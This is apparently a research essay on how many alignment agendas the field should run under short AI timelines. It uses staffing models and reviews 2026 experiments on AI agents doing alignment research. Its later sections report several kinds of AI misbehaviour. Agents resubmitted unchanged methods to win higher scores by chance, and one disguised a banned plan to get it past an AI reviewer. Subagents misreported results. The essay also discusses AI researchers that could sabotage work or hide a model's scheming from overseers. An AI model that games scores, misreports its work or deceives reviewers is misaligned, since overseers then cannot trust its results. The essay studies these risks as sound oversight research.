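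Spreading the six agendas over two independent assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being true, raises the chance that at least one succeeds only to 30 percent. With 24 agendas, the same change raised it from 55 to 68 percent. Six agendas that are each unlikely to succeed seldom produce more than one success, so spreading them avoids less overlap. The field should therefore be more selective about alternatives to its favourite assumption when time is short. Giving half the researchers to a different assumption was worthwhile with ten years left if that assumption had at least a 30 percent chance of being true, but with five years left it needs about a 52 percent chance.

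### The argument for more

Kidd drew the opposite conclusion from short timelines. His 2023 memo argues for running more alignment research in parallel, and the first reason it gives is that the existing teams might not have enough time for steps that must be done one after another. Extra teams can't speed up those steps, but one of them may find a shorter route.

The staffing model can't test this idea, because every agenda in it takes the same amount of work. The model of three-stage agendas from an earlier section can, because their length varies by chance. One person takes an average of ten years to finish each stage, and a team of *n* works *n*^0.5 times as fast. Suppose that a field of 100 researchers divides into equal teams, each working on its own agenda, and that each agenda has an independent 10 percent chance of being sound.

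| How the 100 researchers divide | Chance of a success within 10 years | Chance of a success within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people working alone | 55% | 13% |
| 50 teams of 2 | 58% | 16% |
| 25 teams of 4 | 56% | 18% |
| 10 teams of 10 | 47% | 19% |
| 5 teams of 20 | 35% | 18% |
| 1 team of 100 | 10% | 9% |

Teams of two do best with ten years left, but with five, teams of ten do slightly better than the alternatives, because a person working alone would have to be lucky in all three stages. A shorter deadline favours fewer and larger teams, though putting everyone on one agenda is the worst choice at both deadlines. The result also depends on λ. When λ is 0.2, people working alone do best at either deadline, which supports Kidd.

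Another argument for more agendas is that a field with little time can't recover from choosing wrongly. Suppose researchers consolidate around one approach and learn after three years that it doesn't work. If they started with ten years, they have seven left, and in the staffing model each new agenda needs about 51 people. If they started with five, they have two left, and each new agenda needs 625 people, more than the whole field. A rival agenda already under way would have a head start, and its staff would not need to learn the subject from scratch.

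A short deadline also makes it harder to fix the shortage of research leads that Kidd described. He thought leads with their own view of the danger adapt better when a new kind of AI system changes the problem. Such leads take years to train, so a field with five years left has to work mostly with those it already has.

### When work is worth most

The philosopher Toby Ord considered a related question in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He asked whether people who want to reduce the risk of human extinction should work now or later.

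Ord's main reason for waiting is what he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that it was the wrong kind, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done decades early has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

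Other work is worth more if people do it early. Changing direction, learning a skill and making an organisation more efficient all bring more benefit when more work remains. New recruits can recruit others, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting might plausibly produce a hundred hours of later work. Serial research also has to start early, but he was least sure how early. The business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most, much less than the decades in Soares's example.

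Ord assumed, based on a survey of experts, that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. A reader replied that even someone unsure whether AI would arrive in 10 years or 50 might do better to prepare for the earlier date, when few other people would have worked on the problem. Another commenter objected that a person who starts early only solves the easy problems that later researchers would otherwise have solved. That is true if the later researchers start in time, but many of them would not if AI arrived in ten years.

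If the November 2026 forecast is right, the field is already in Ord's late period. Researchers can now study something close to the systems they worry about, which makes direct work more valuable. Recruiting has become less valuable. Suppose a senior researcher spends a year training someone who becomes productive after two years. With ten years left, the field gets eight years of the trainee's work in return for that year of training. With three years left it gets one year of work, and with two it gets none.

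If the panel is right, nearsightedness is still a problem. A large team that spends the next decade on today's language models might be preparing for systems that nobody builds. Ord's reasoning would then favour starting with several small groups, partly to find out which questions matter, and making larger commitments once researchers can see what the later systems look like. He made an exception for some early technical research, if it helps people choose a direction or attracts others to the field.

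### Preparing for several deadlines

Funders can plan for more than one forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or if it fails when events take longer. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 20 percent chance that full automation of coding would come after January 2035. He had lowered his model's probabilities because they felt too confident.

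When extra people can speed up the work, running a few agendas at a time protects the field whether timelines turn out to be short or long. Suppose the field has 600 people and is equally likely to have five years or ten. If it runs 24 agendas with 25 people each, they all finish in year ten, and its chance of success is 46 percent. If it runs 6 agendas with 100 people each, they finish in year five, and it can start 6 equally promising ones if it has another five years. Its chance of success is then 59 percent. The 24 small teams are better only if the field is at least 70 percent confident that it has ten years.

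Waiting to see whether timelines are long doesn't work for agendas that extra people can't speed up. These need to start now, because a funder who waits three years may have used up the time the agenda needed.

A simple example has 100 researchers and two independent agendas. The quick agenda can finish before any plausible deadline, and *n* people give it a 0.4(1 − e^(−*n*/30)) chance of success. The slow agenda has a higher ceiling, 0.6 instead of 0.4, but it is useless if AI arrives early.

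| Chance that there is time for the slow agenda | Best split (quick–slow) | Success with the best split | Everyone on the quick agenda | Everyone on the slow agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85–15 | 39.1% | 38.6% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 57–43 | 49.1% | 38.6% | 28.9% |
| 90% | 42–58 | 62.4% | 38.6% | 52.1% |

The slow agenda should get its first researcher once the chance of having enough time exceeds about 4 percent. Even someone who mostly believes the 2027 forecast should therefore keep a few people on it. The quick agenda also keeps a large share of researchers when there is probably enough time, because it works either way. The case for the slow agenda depends on its high ceiling. If that ceiling were 6 percent instead of 60, the threshold for the first researcher would rise from about 4 percent to about 39.

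In the top row, the best split gains only half a point. If 15 people were below the critical mass needed to make progress, it would be better to put everyone on the quick agenda.

### Aiming only at the first AI researchers

A field short of time can also attempt less. Researchers could align only the first systems able to do alignment research and have those systems help with the rest, as in the case for iterative alignment.

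In the staffing model, this lowers *W*. The number of people an agenda needs depends only on *W* divided by *T*, so halving the work offsets halving the time. With five years left, an agenda of 25 years' work needs 25 people, and the field can support 24 agendas again. With two years left, it needs about 156 people, so the field can support three agendas instead of none.

Aligning only the first AI researchers is worth less than solving the whole problem, because success then depends on those systems completing the work. Let *r* be the chance that they do. With five years left, the field has a 92 percent chance of achieving this smaller goal, so its overall chance of success is 0.92*r*. That beats the 47 percent chance from attempting the whole problem if *r* is above about 0.51. With two years left, the larger goal is out of reach in this model, so the smaller one is better whatever *r*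 is.

All 24 agendas depend on the same *r*, so adding more of them can't protect the field if AI systems turn out to be bad at alignment research or to sabotage it. The smaller goal of aligning the first AI researchers also has an earlier deadline, since they will probably arrive before the most dangerous systems. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to meet even this goal. They warn that using misaligned AI researchers to build their own successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. The best available evidence about *r* is how much alignment work today's AI systems can do, which the next section examines.

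### How long to wait for evidence

Waiting for a test lowers the chance of success more when time is short. Suppose the field of 600 people spends a year testing its agendas before assigning people to them. If it starts with ten years, it can then support 19 agendas instead of 24, and its chance of success falls from 92 to 86 percent. If it starts with five, it can support 3 instead of 6, and its chance falls from 47 to 27 percent.

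The test can make up for this loss by helping the field choose better agendas. With ten years, it breaks even if it raises each chosen agenda's chance of being sound from 10 to about 12.5 percent. With five years, it has to raise that chance to 19 percent. A field with little time should therefore still run blind trials that take a few weeks, but skip most year-long comparisons and assign people on weaker evidence.

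Shorter timelines also affect when to end work on a rival approach. In the earlier example, a group of six had a 4 percent chance of showing that the field should switch to its approach, and switching would add 30 percentage points to the chance of success. If little time remained after the discovery, switching might add only 10 points. The group would then add 0.4 points on average, about the same as its members would add by working on the leading approach. A rival that can't produce results until it is too late for the field to switch is worth keeping only if it might succeed by itself.

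None of this lowers the standard for trusting a method with a dangerous system. Continuing to test has greater downsides when the deadline is short, but an untested method is just as risky.

The deadline is also partly a choice. The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down, and Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In the staffing model, moving the deadline from five years to six lets the field support eight agendas instead of six and raises its chance of success from 47 to 57 percent. Without the delay, the field would need a third more researchers to achieve the same result. Moving the deadline from ten years to eleven adds only about three percentage points, so a year's delay helps most when the field has little time left.

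## What changes when AI systems do much of the research?

Aligning only the first AI researchers is a sensible goal if those systems can finish the work, so it matters how much alignment research AI can already do. This also affects how many agendas the field can run, because AI labour is cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour and spent about $4 an hour running each AI researcher.

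In the staffing model, 600 researchers could support 24 agendas with ten years left, or 6 with five years left. If the same money bought 37.5 times as much labour, and an hour of AI work were worth an hour of human work, those numbers would rise to 900 and 225. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) complained in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them, a problem that cheap AI researchers would seem to solve.

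But an agenda needs more than labour. In an earlier example, a field with $30 million for computing, or with 15 people able to lead, could run only 15 agendas however many researchers it hired. AI researchers don't change either limit. Requarth's *AI won’t fix a broken system* repeats a comparison of speeding up science with AI to widening a road when a tollbooth is causing the delay. The number of agendas a field can run is the smallest of several ratios, such as its labour divided by the labour each agenda needs, or its computing power divided by the computing power each agenda needs. If AI makes labour abundant, some other ratio sets the number. Two experiments from 2026 help identify which one.

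### Research with a score

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic chose ten alignment failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and obeying harmful requests that come with a jailbreak. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small public model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received a score. The agents could read one another's results on a shared forum.

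Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so an agent that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. They rejected methods that copied a stronger model's answers, used benchmark data or damaged the model's general abilities.

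The agents improved their scores on all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They averaged 2.5 years of work in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On deception, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers.

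The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance by about 3 points, the best would score about 8 points above average. Luck of that size could not explain the result on deception, but the agents' many attempts might. A fairer trial would let people keep testing and revising too, though it would cost far more at $150 an hour.

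Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed human direction. In 30 runs, the agents started with a person's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own. Both groups reached similar scores. So when results can be scored, a research lead may not need to choose the starting idea. But people had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules, which took a good deal of judgement.

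Other teams have automated similar tasks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces measurable safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. Wen and colleagues' agents outperformed people at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a task that is also scored numerically.

In a test closer to real model development, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the model Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising that same audit score, so the result is weaker evidence than a score on an audit it had never used. Still, the setup resembles the plan of using one generation of models to align the next.

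### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model, Opus 4.8, questions that no benchmark could settle. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked the papers' authors to grade what the agents wrote. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has drifted from what the model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running AI models, and separate credits for experiments.

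The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and produced complete papers. The authors found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when these tests failed, and settled for weaker ones. The agent studying personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other tried some detection methods without success and concluded that no such method could exist, which one author called a huge leap.

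Criticism didn't help much. The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended accepting either paper and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a different approach.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same problems. They had also asked twelve collaborators beforehand to estimate the chance that an agent would earn at least a weak acceptance. The median estimate was 30 percent, so a rejection was not very surprising.

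Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They plan to test stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, so their findings may soon be out of date. But both experiments used Opus 4.8, so the underlying model can't explain their contrasting results. The most obvious difference between the experiments is that Chen and colleagues' agents could see after half an hour whether an idea had worked.

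### Computing power, judgement and checking

Computing power was not the main shortage in either experiment. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, and training each for half an hour would take about 800 processor-hours, or 33 days on a single processor. Kirgis and colleagues' two main runs ended with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full amount in just over two days and did no better.

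Shortages of computing power will probably appear when tests take longer. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may only show up after an AI system has worked on a task for days. If one test took three days instead of 30 minutes, the same 800 hours would allow 11 tests instead of 1,601. Such a shortage favours pursuing many agendas that need only small models or mathematics, but few that need long runs on the largest models.

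Resolution also expects access to be a problem, because it thinks AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with outsiders who lack strong security. A large organisation can afford that security more easily than several small ones can. This is a reason to have fewer organisations, but not fewer agendas. Resolution plans to give a handful of research directors substantial control over what they work on and whom they hire, so that one secure organisation can still pursue several agendas.

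Judgement is a tighter limit. Suppose an agenda's lead spends a quarter of their time deciding what to try, when to stop and what a result means, and AI systems can do the rest. That lead could then run four agendas, and a field with 15 leads could run 60. If each agenda has an independent 10 percent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound rises from 79 percent to over 99 percent. If all the agendas also depend on a single assumption that has a 60 percent chance of being true, that chance rises only from 48 to 60 percent.

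This calculation assumes that a lead can check in only occasionally. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours, so a lead who checked once a week would have found the project already over. Until agents get better at noticing when they have gone wrong, the number of agendas a lead can run depends on how often each one needs redirecting. A lead who must step in every few hours can probably run no more agendas than before, though each will produce more experiments.

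The third limit is checking the work. Chen and colleagues had the agents write a short paper about each method so that people could understand it. At two hours per paper, a skilled reader would need about a year and a half of full-time work to read all 1,601. The researchers instead relied on AI systems to look for cheating, and these flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it had disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. The count leaves out any cheating that the AI systems missed.

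Adding an agenda can do harm if nobody has time to check its results. In the earlier example, ten agendas gave about a 40 percent chance that the field would wrongly accept at least one. With 100 such agendas, at least one wrong acceptance would be almost certain.

### Do many copies of one model count as many researchers?

The 900 agendas in the opening calculation would be 900 independent attempts only if the AI researchers had independent ideas. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may favor the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

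Suppose a field asks *n* copies how promising an agenda is and averages their answers. If the errors in any two answers have a correlation of ρ, the average is as accurate as one from this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, ten copies are equivalent to 5.3 independent judges, 100 to 9.2 and 1,000 to 9.9. No number of copies is equivalent to more than ten independent judges. If the field instead uses five different models, with a correlation of 0.1 between copies of the same model and 0.05 between copies of different models, the maximum rises to about 17. Nobody has measured these correlations for judgements about research, but several teams have measured how similar AI-generated ideas are.

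Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, using five language models and five ways of organising the agents. They converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the average distance between ideas in the same area. The average distance was 7.5 percent smaller for AI ideas than for papers written by people. The gap is modest, and it is hard to say what a given distance means for scientific progress.

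People's research ideas had more varied motivations than language models' ideas in a comparison by Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026). *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* collected the ideas behind 11,683 published papers and gave nine models the earlier work that had probably inspired each one. The need to connect separate lines of work motivated 12.1 percent of people's ideas, compared with between 47.1 and 64.2 percent of the models' ideas. The study sorted motivations into seven kinds. By a standard measure of variety, people's ideas were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over about six kinds, and the models' ideas as if spread evenly over three or four. The models were told to look for gaps across the papers, which may have pushed them towards connecting things.

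Using several models instead of one helps a little. In Tang and Yang's data, ideas from different models differed more than ideas within a single set, but this closed only about a third of the gap with human papers. Generating more ideas also has limits. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only papers published by the end of 2025. The proposals matched the ideas in papers that researchers published in 2026 only 18 percent as well as those papers matched one another. Increasing the number of proposals up to 17-fold did not bring the match close to the human level.

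To test whether the unmatched proposals were good ideas that people had missed, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals without knowing who had written them. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper got the worst reviews. Still, expert reviewers can share their field's blind spots, and a young field may need ideas that its current experts dislike. Also, none of the four research areas in the study was alignment.

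Only 10.5 percent of the AI ideas in Tang and Yang's study raised a research question that was missing from the papers the agents started with, whereas 90.4 percent used a new method. The first figure may be the most worrying one for a field without a paradigm, because alignment researchers disagree about which questions matter, and agents that keep the old questions can't do much to settle that disagreement. Most of the models in the study were small, but the most capable one, GPT-5.4, produced a narrower range of ideas than any of the others.

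Similar results have appeared outside research. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), customers were more willing to buy products thought up by AI than by people, but the AI ideas were more alike. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that a system can therefore score well for novelty on each idea while the overall range of ideas narrows.

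Similarity between ideas is less of a problem once people agree on the goal and can measure progress. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique, and agents that explored more widely did not score higher. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method did much better in audits of power seeking but worse in audits of sycophancy. Agents also gained from sharing information through a forum. Without it, their score on sycophancy fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, though each condition was run only once.

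Copies of a model can divide up the experiments within an agenda, but they are a poor substitute for people with different views of the problem. People can give the copies different premises to work from, though this adds variety only if the people disagree.

### How automated research could mislead its reviewers

Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing evidence that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next, and the research produces a final estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming against its overseers. People would use this estimate to decide whether to deploy the model.

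They are concerned about tasks that have no clear measure of success and that people tend to judge wrongly, such as deciding what to infer about a more capable model from tests on today's models, or combining many results that may all be wrong for the same reason.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why mistakes by AI researchers may be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to leave in place the errors reviewers miss, as critics of iterative alignment also argue. Agents may also make mistakes unlike those people make, such as giving a test of scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it. They can produce more research than people can read, and some of it may rest on arguments no person can follow. Because agents share weights and training data, they are also more likely to make the same errors.

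They illustrate the last problem with ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming but all depend on one theory of how models behave. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the model is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper has a 90 percent chance of a reassuring result if the model isn't scheming and a 30 percent chance if it is. If all ten results are reassuring and independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000.

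Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is false, and that if it is, the papers are just as likely to be reassuring about a scheming model as about one that isn't scheming. With that 10 percent chance included, the chance that the model is scheming is about 9 percent. Cheap AI labour makes it easy to add a hundred more papers based on the same theory, but they would leave the chance of scheming at about 9 percent. One more paper that didn't depend on the theory would cut it to about 3 percent.

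Bowkis and colleagues support their argument mostly with reasoning and examples, and nobody has yet measured whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research. The evidence from Kirgis and colleagues is mixed. Subagents misreported results five times, but the agent in charge caught it each time. The AI reviewers also found many real faults. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers can tell good research from bad.

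Bowkis and colleagues say in a footnote that steering a body of research is one of the tasks that people tend to judge wrongly. Steering involves deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole collection is broad enough. An AI system that made these decisions could concentrate a field on one set of assumptions without anyone noticing, because each choice might look reasonable to a reviewer.

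### Theory as a second filter

Resolution addresses this problem by having theory and experiment check each other. An agent might propose an idea that does well in experiments by luck but can't be derived from a theory. It might also propose a theorem that is sound for a simplified network but irrelevant to real ones. An idea is less likely to pass both checks by mistake, so Resolution thinks researchers who use theory can safely hand over more of the work to AI systems.

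The benefit can be large if the two checks make different mistakes. Suppose agents pursue 200 ideas, of which four are sound. An experimental test passes 90 percent of sound ideas and 5 percent of unsound ones.

| Check | Sound ideas that pass | Unsound ideas that pass | Share of passing ideas that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment alone | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% |
| Experiment and an equally accurate, independent theoretical check | 3.2 | 0.5 | 87% |
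| The same two checks, but half of the unsound ideas that pass the experiment also pass the theoretical check | 3.2 | 4.9 | 40% |

The bottom row shows what might happen if one AI system both ran the experiment and wrote the theory, or if both checks relied on the same picture of how networks learn. Resolution suggests having models from different companies check one another's work, which should help with the first problem.

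AI systems have improved quickly at mathematics. Resolution cites a model that recently settled a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Soares had thought that adding people would speed up theory less than any other kind of research. If AI systems can work through proofs in days, some theoretical agendas may finish by deadlines they would otherwise miss.

But Resolution's theorems will describe simplified systems, so even a formal proof won't remove the need for experiments. Resolution also says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the best researchers' sense of which theorems are worth proving. Theory can therefore reduce the work of checking, but it still needs people with judgement. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are honest.

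### The pull towards whatever is easy to score

A defender of automation can reply that much of alignment research doesn't face these problems. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, says that a lot of empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Chen and colleagues' results support him, since they measured progress with benchmarks, checked it on tests the agents hadn't seen, and found real improvements in how models behaved. A company that wants its next model to deceive people less often can use this kind of research now.

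The reply is convincing for the tasks it covers, but it gives researchers a reason to choose those tasks. In the earlier example, suppose agenda A has a clear score and agenda B doesn't, and that AI makes each researcher on A ten times as productive but doesn't help those on B. The chance that A succeeds with *n* people is then 0.6(1 − e^(−10*n*/30)), while B's chance is unchanged.

| How 100 researchers divide (A–B) | Chance of at least one success |
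|---|---|
| 69–31, the best split before AI helped | 68% |
| 81–19, where people end up if each wants the best chance of a prize | 66% |
| 19–81, the best split with AI's help | 71% |

The field should move most of its people to B, because 19 researchers with AI's help already bring A very close to its highest possible chance of success. But when researchers compete for credit, the number on A rises slightly, from 78 before automation to 81 after it. The gains in the table are small because B is only half as promising as A. If B's highest possible chance of success equaled A's, keeping too many researchers on A would do more harm.

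A study of other sciences suggests that this pull is real. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers, using a language model to identify those whose authors had used AI. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.85 times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.63 percent fall in the range of topics that scientists studied and 22 percent less engagement between scientists. James Evans, a coauthor, also worked on the studies of large fields and of biomedical research strategies discussed in an earlier section. His group's summary, *The Thrill of Surprise*, attributes the narrowing to local incentives that lead scientists to optimise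 what they already know.

The range of topics shrank by less than 5 percent, and the study can't show that AI caused it, since scientists who adopt new tools may differ from those who don't. Physics World reports that the papers came from physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine and went back to 1980, so most of them predate today's research agents. Hao and colleagues therefore provide evidence that AI narrows research, but little evidence of how much it will narrow alignment research.

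Automation may also speed up alignment research less than capabilities research. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that companies can measure AI's abilities objectively, for example by revenue, but have to judge alignment subjectively, so capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate. Chen and colleagues similarly expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability if the failures that matter take days to observe.

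People could reduce the pull by turning unscored problems into scored ones. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system on the record of earlier models to forecast which new failures the next generation will have. They also suggest automatically building tests from a few examples of a newly discovered failure. But Bowkis and colleagues warn about the next step, in which agents design the measures that other agents optimise. A flaw in such a measure would affect every result that relied on it.

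### When should the number of agendas rise?

If labour costs almost nothing, the main price of another agenda is the chance that people will rely on it when it is wrong. Another agenda is worth adding if

*s* × *t* × *G* > (1 − *s*) × *f* × *L*

Here *s* is the chance that the agenda is sound, *t* is the chance that the field accepts it if it is sound, *f* is the chance that the field accepts it if it is unsound, *G* is the gain from accepting a sound agenda, and *L* is the loss from relying on an unsound one. The table uses the checks from the example above.

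| Check | Lowest chance of being sound if the loss equals the gain | If the loss is ten times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment alone | 5% | 36% |
| Experiment and theory, independent | 0.3% | 3% |
| Experiment and theory, with half of the experiment's errors shared | 3% | 24% |

This rule does not include the cost of labour. In work on today's models, developers can usually correct a mistake, so the loss may be no larger than the gain, and a field with good tests can reasonably try ideas that are unlikely to work. The loss could be enormous for a method that people will trust with a system more capable than themselves, and there better checks will do more to justify a new agenda than cheaper researchers will.

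The number of agendas should therefore rise when:

- a new agenda comes with a test that outsiders trust and can run quickly, or with proofs that they can check
- agents learn to drop a failing approach and start again, so that one lead can run several agendas. Shadow evaluations, as Kirgis and colleagues call their method, could show this if authors began to accept a good share of the agents' papers.
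- the new agendas rest on assumptions that existing ones reject, and people or models that don't share those assumptions examine the results

It should not rise when:

- results are already waiting for somebody competent to read them
- each new agenda needs long experiments on the largest models, and would take computing power from agendas that are close to an answer
- one model proposes the ideas, does the research and reviews it
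- AI has sped up only the agendas that have a score. In that case, the people it frees should join existing agendas without one, as in the 19–81 split, before they start another that is easy to measure.

These conditions can change within months as models improve. A funder who is unsure which list applies could compare how many results its agendas produce each month with how many an independent reader has checked. If the gap is growing, the next grant should pay for checking.
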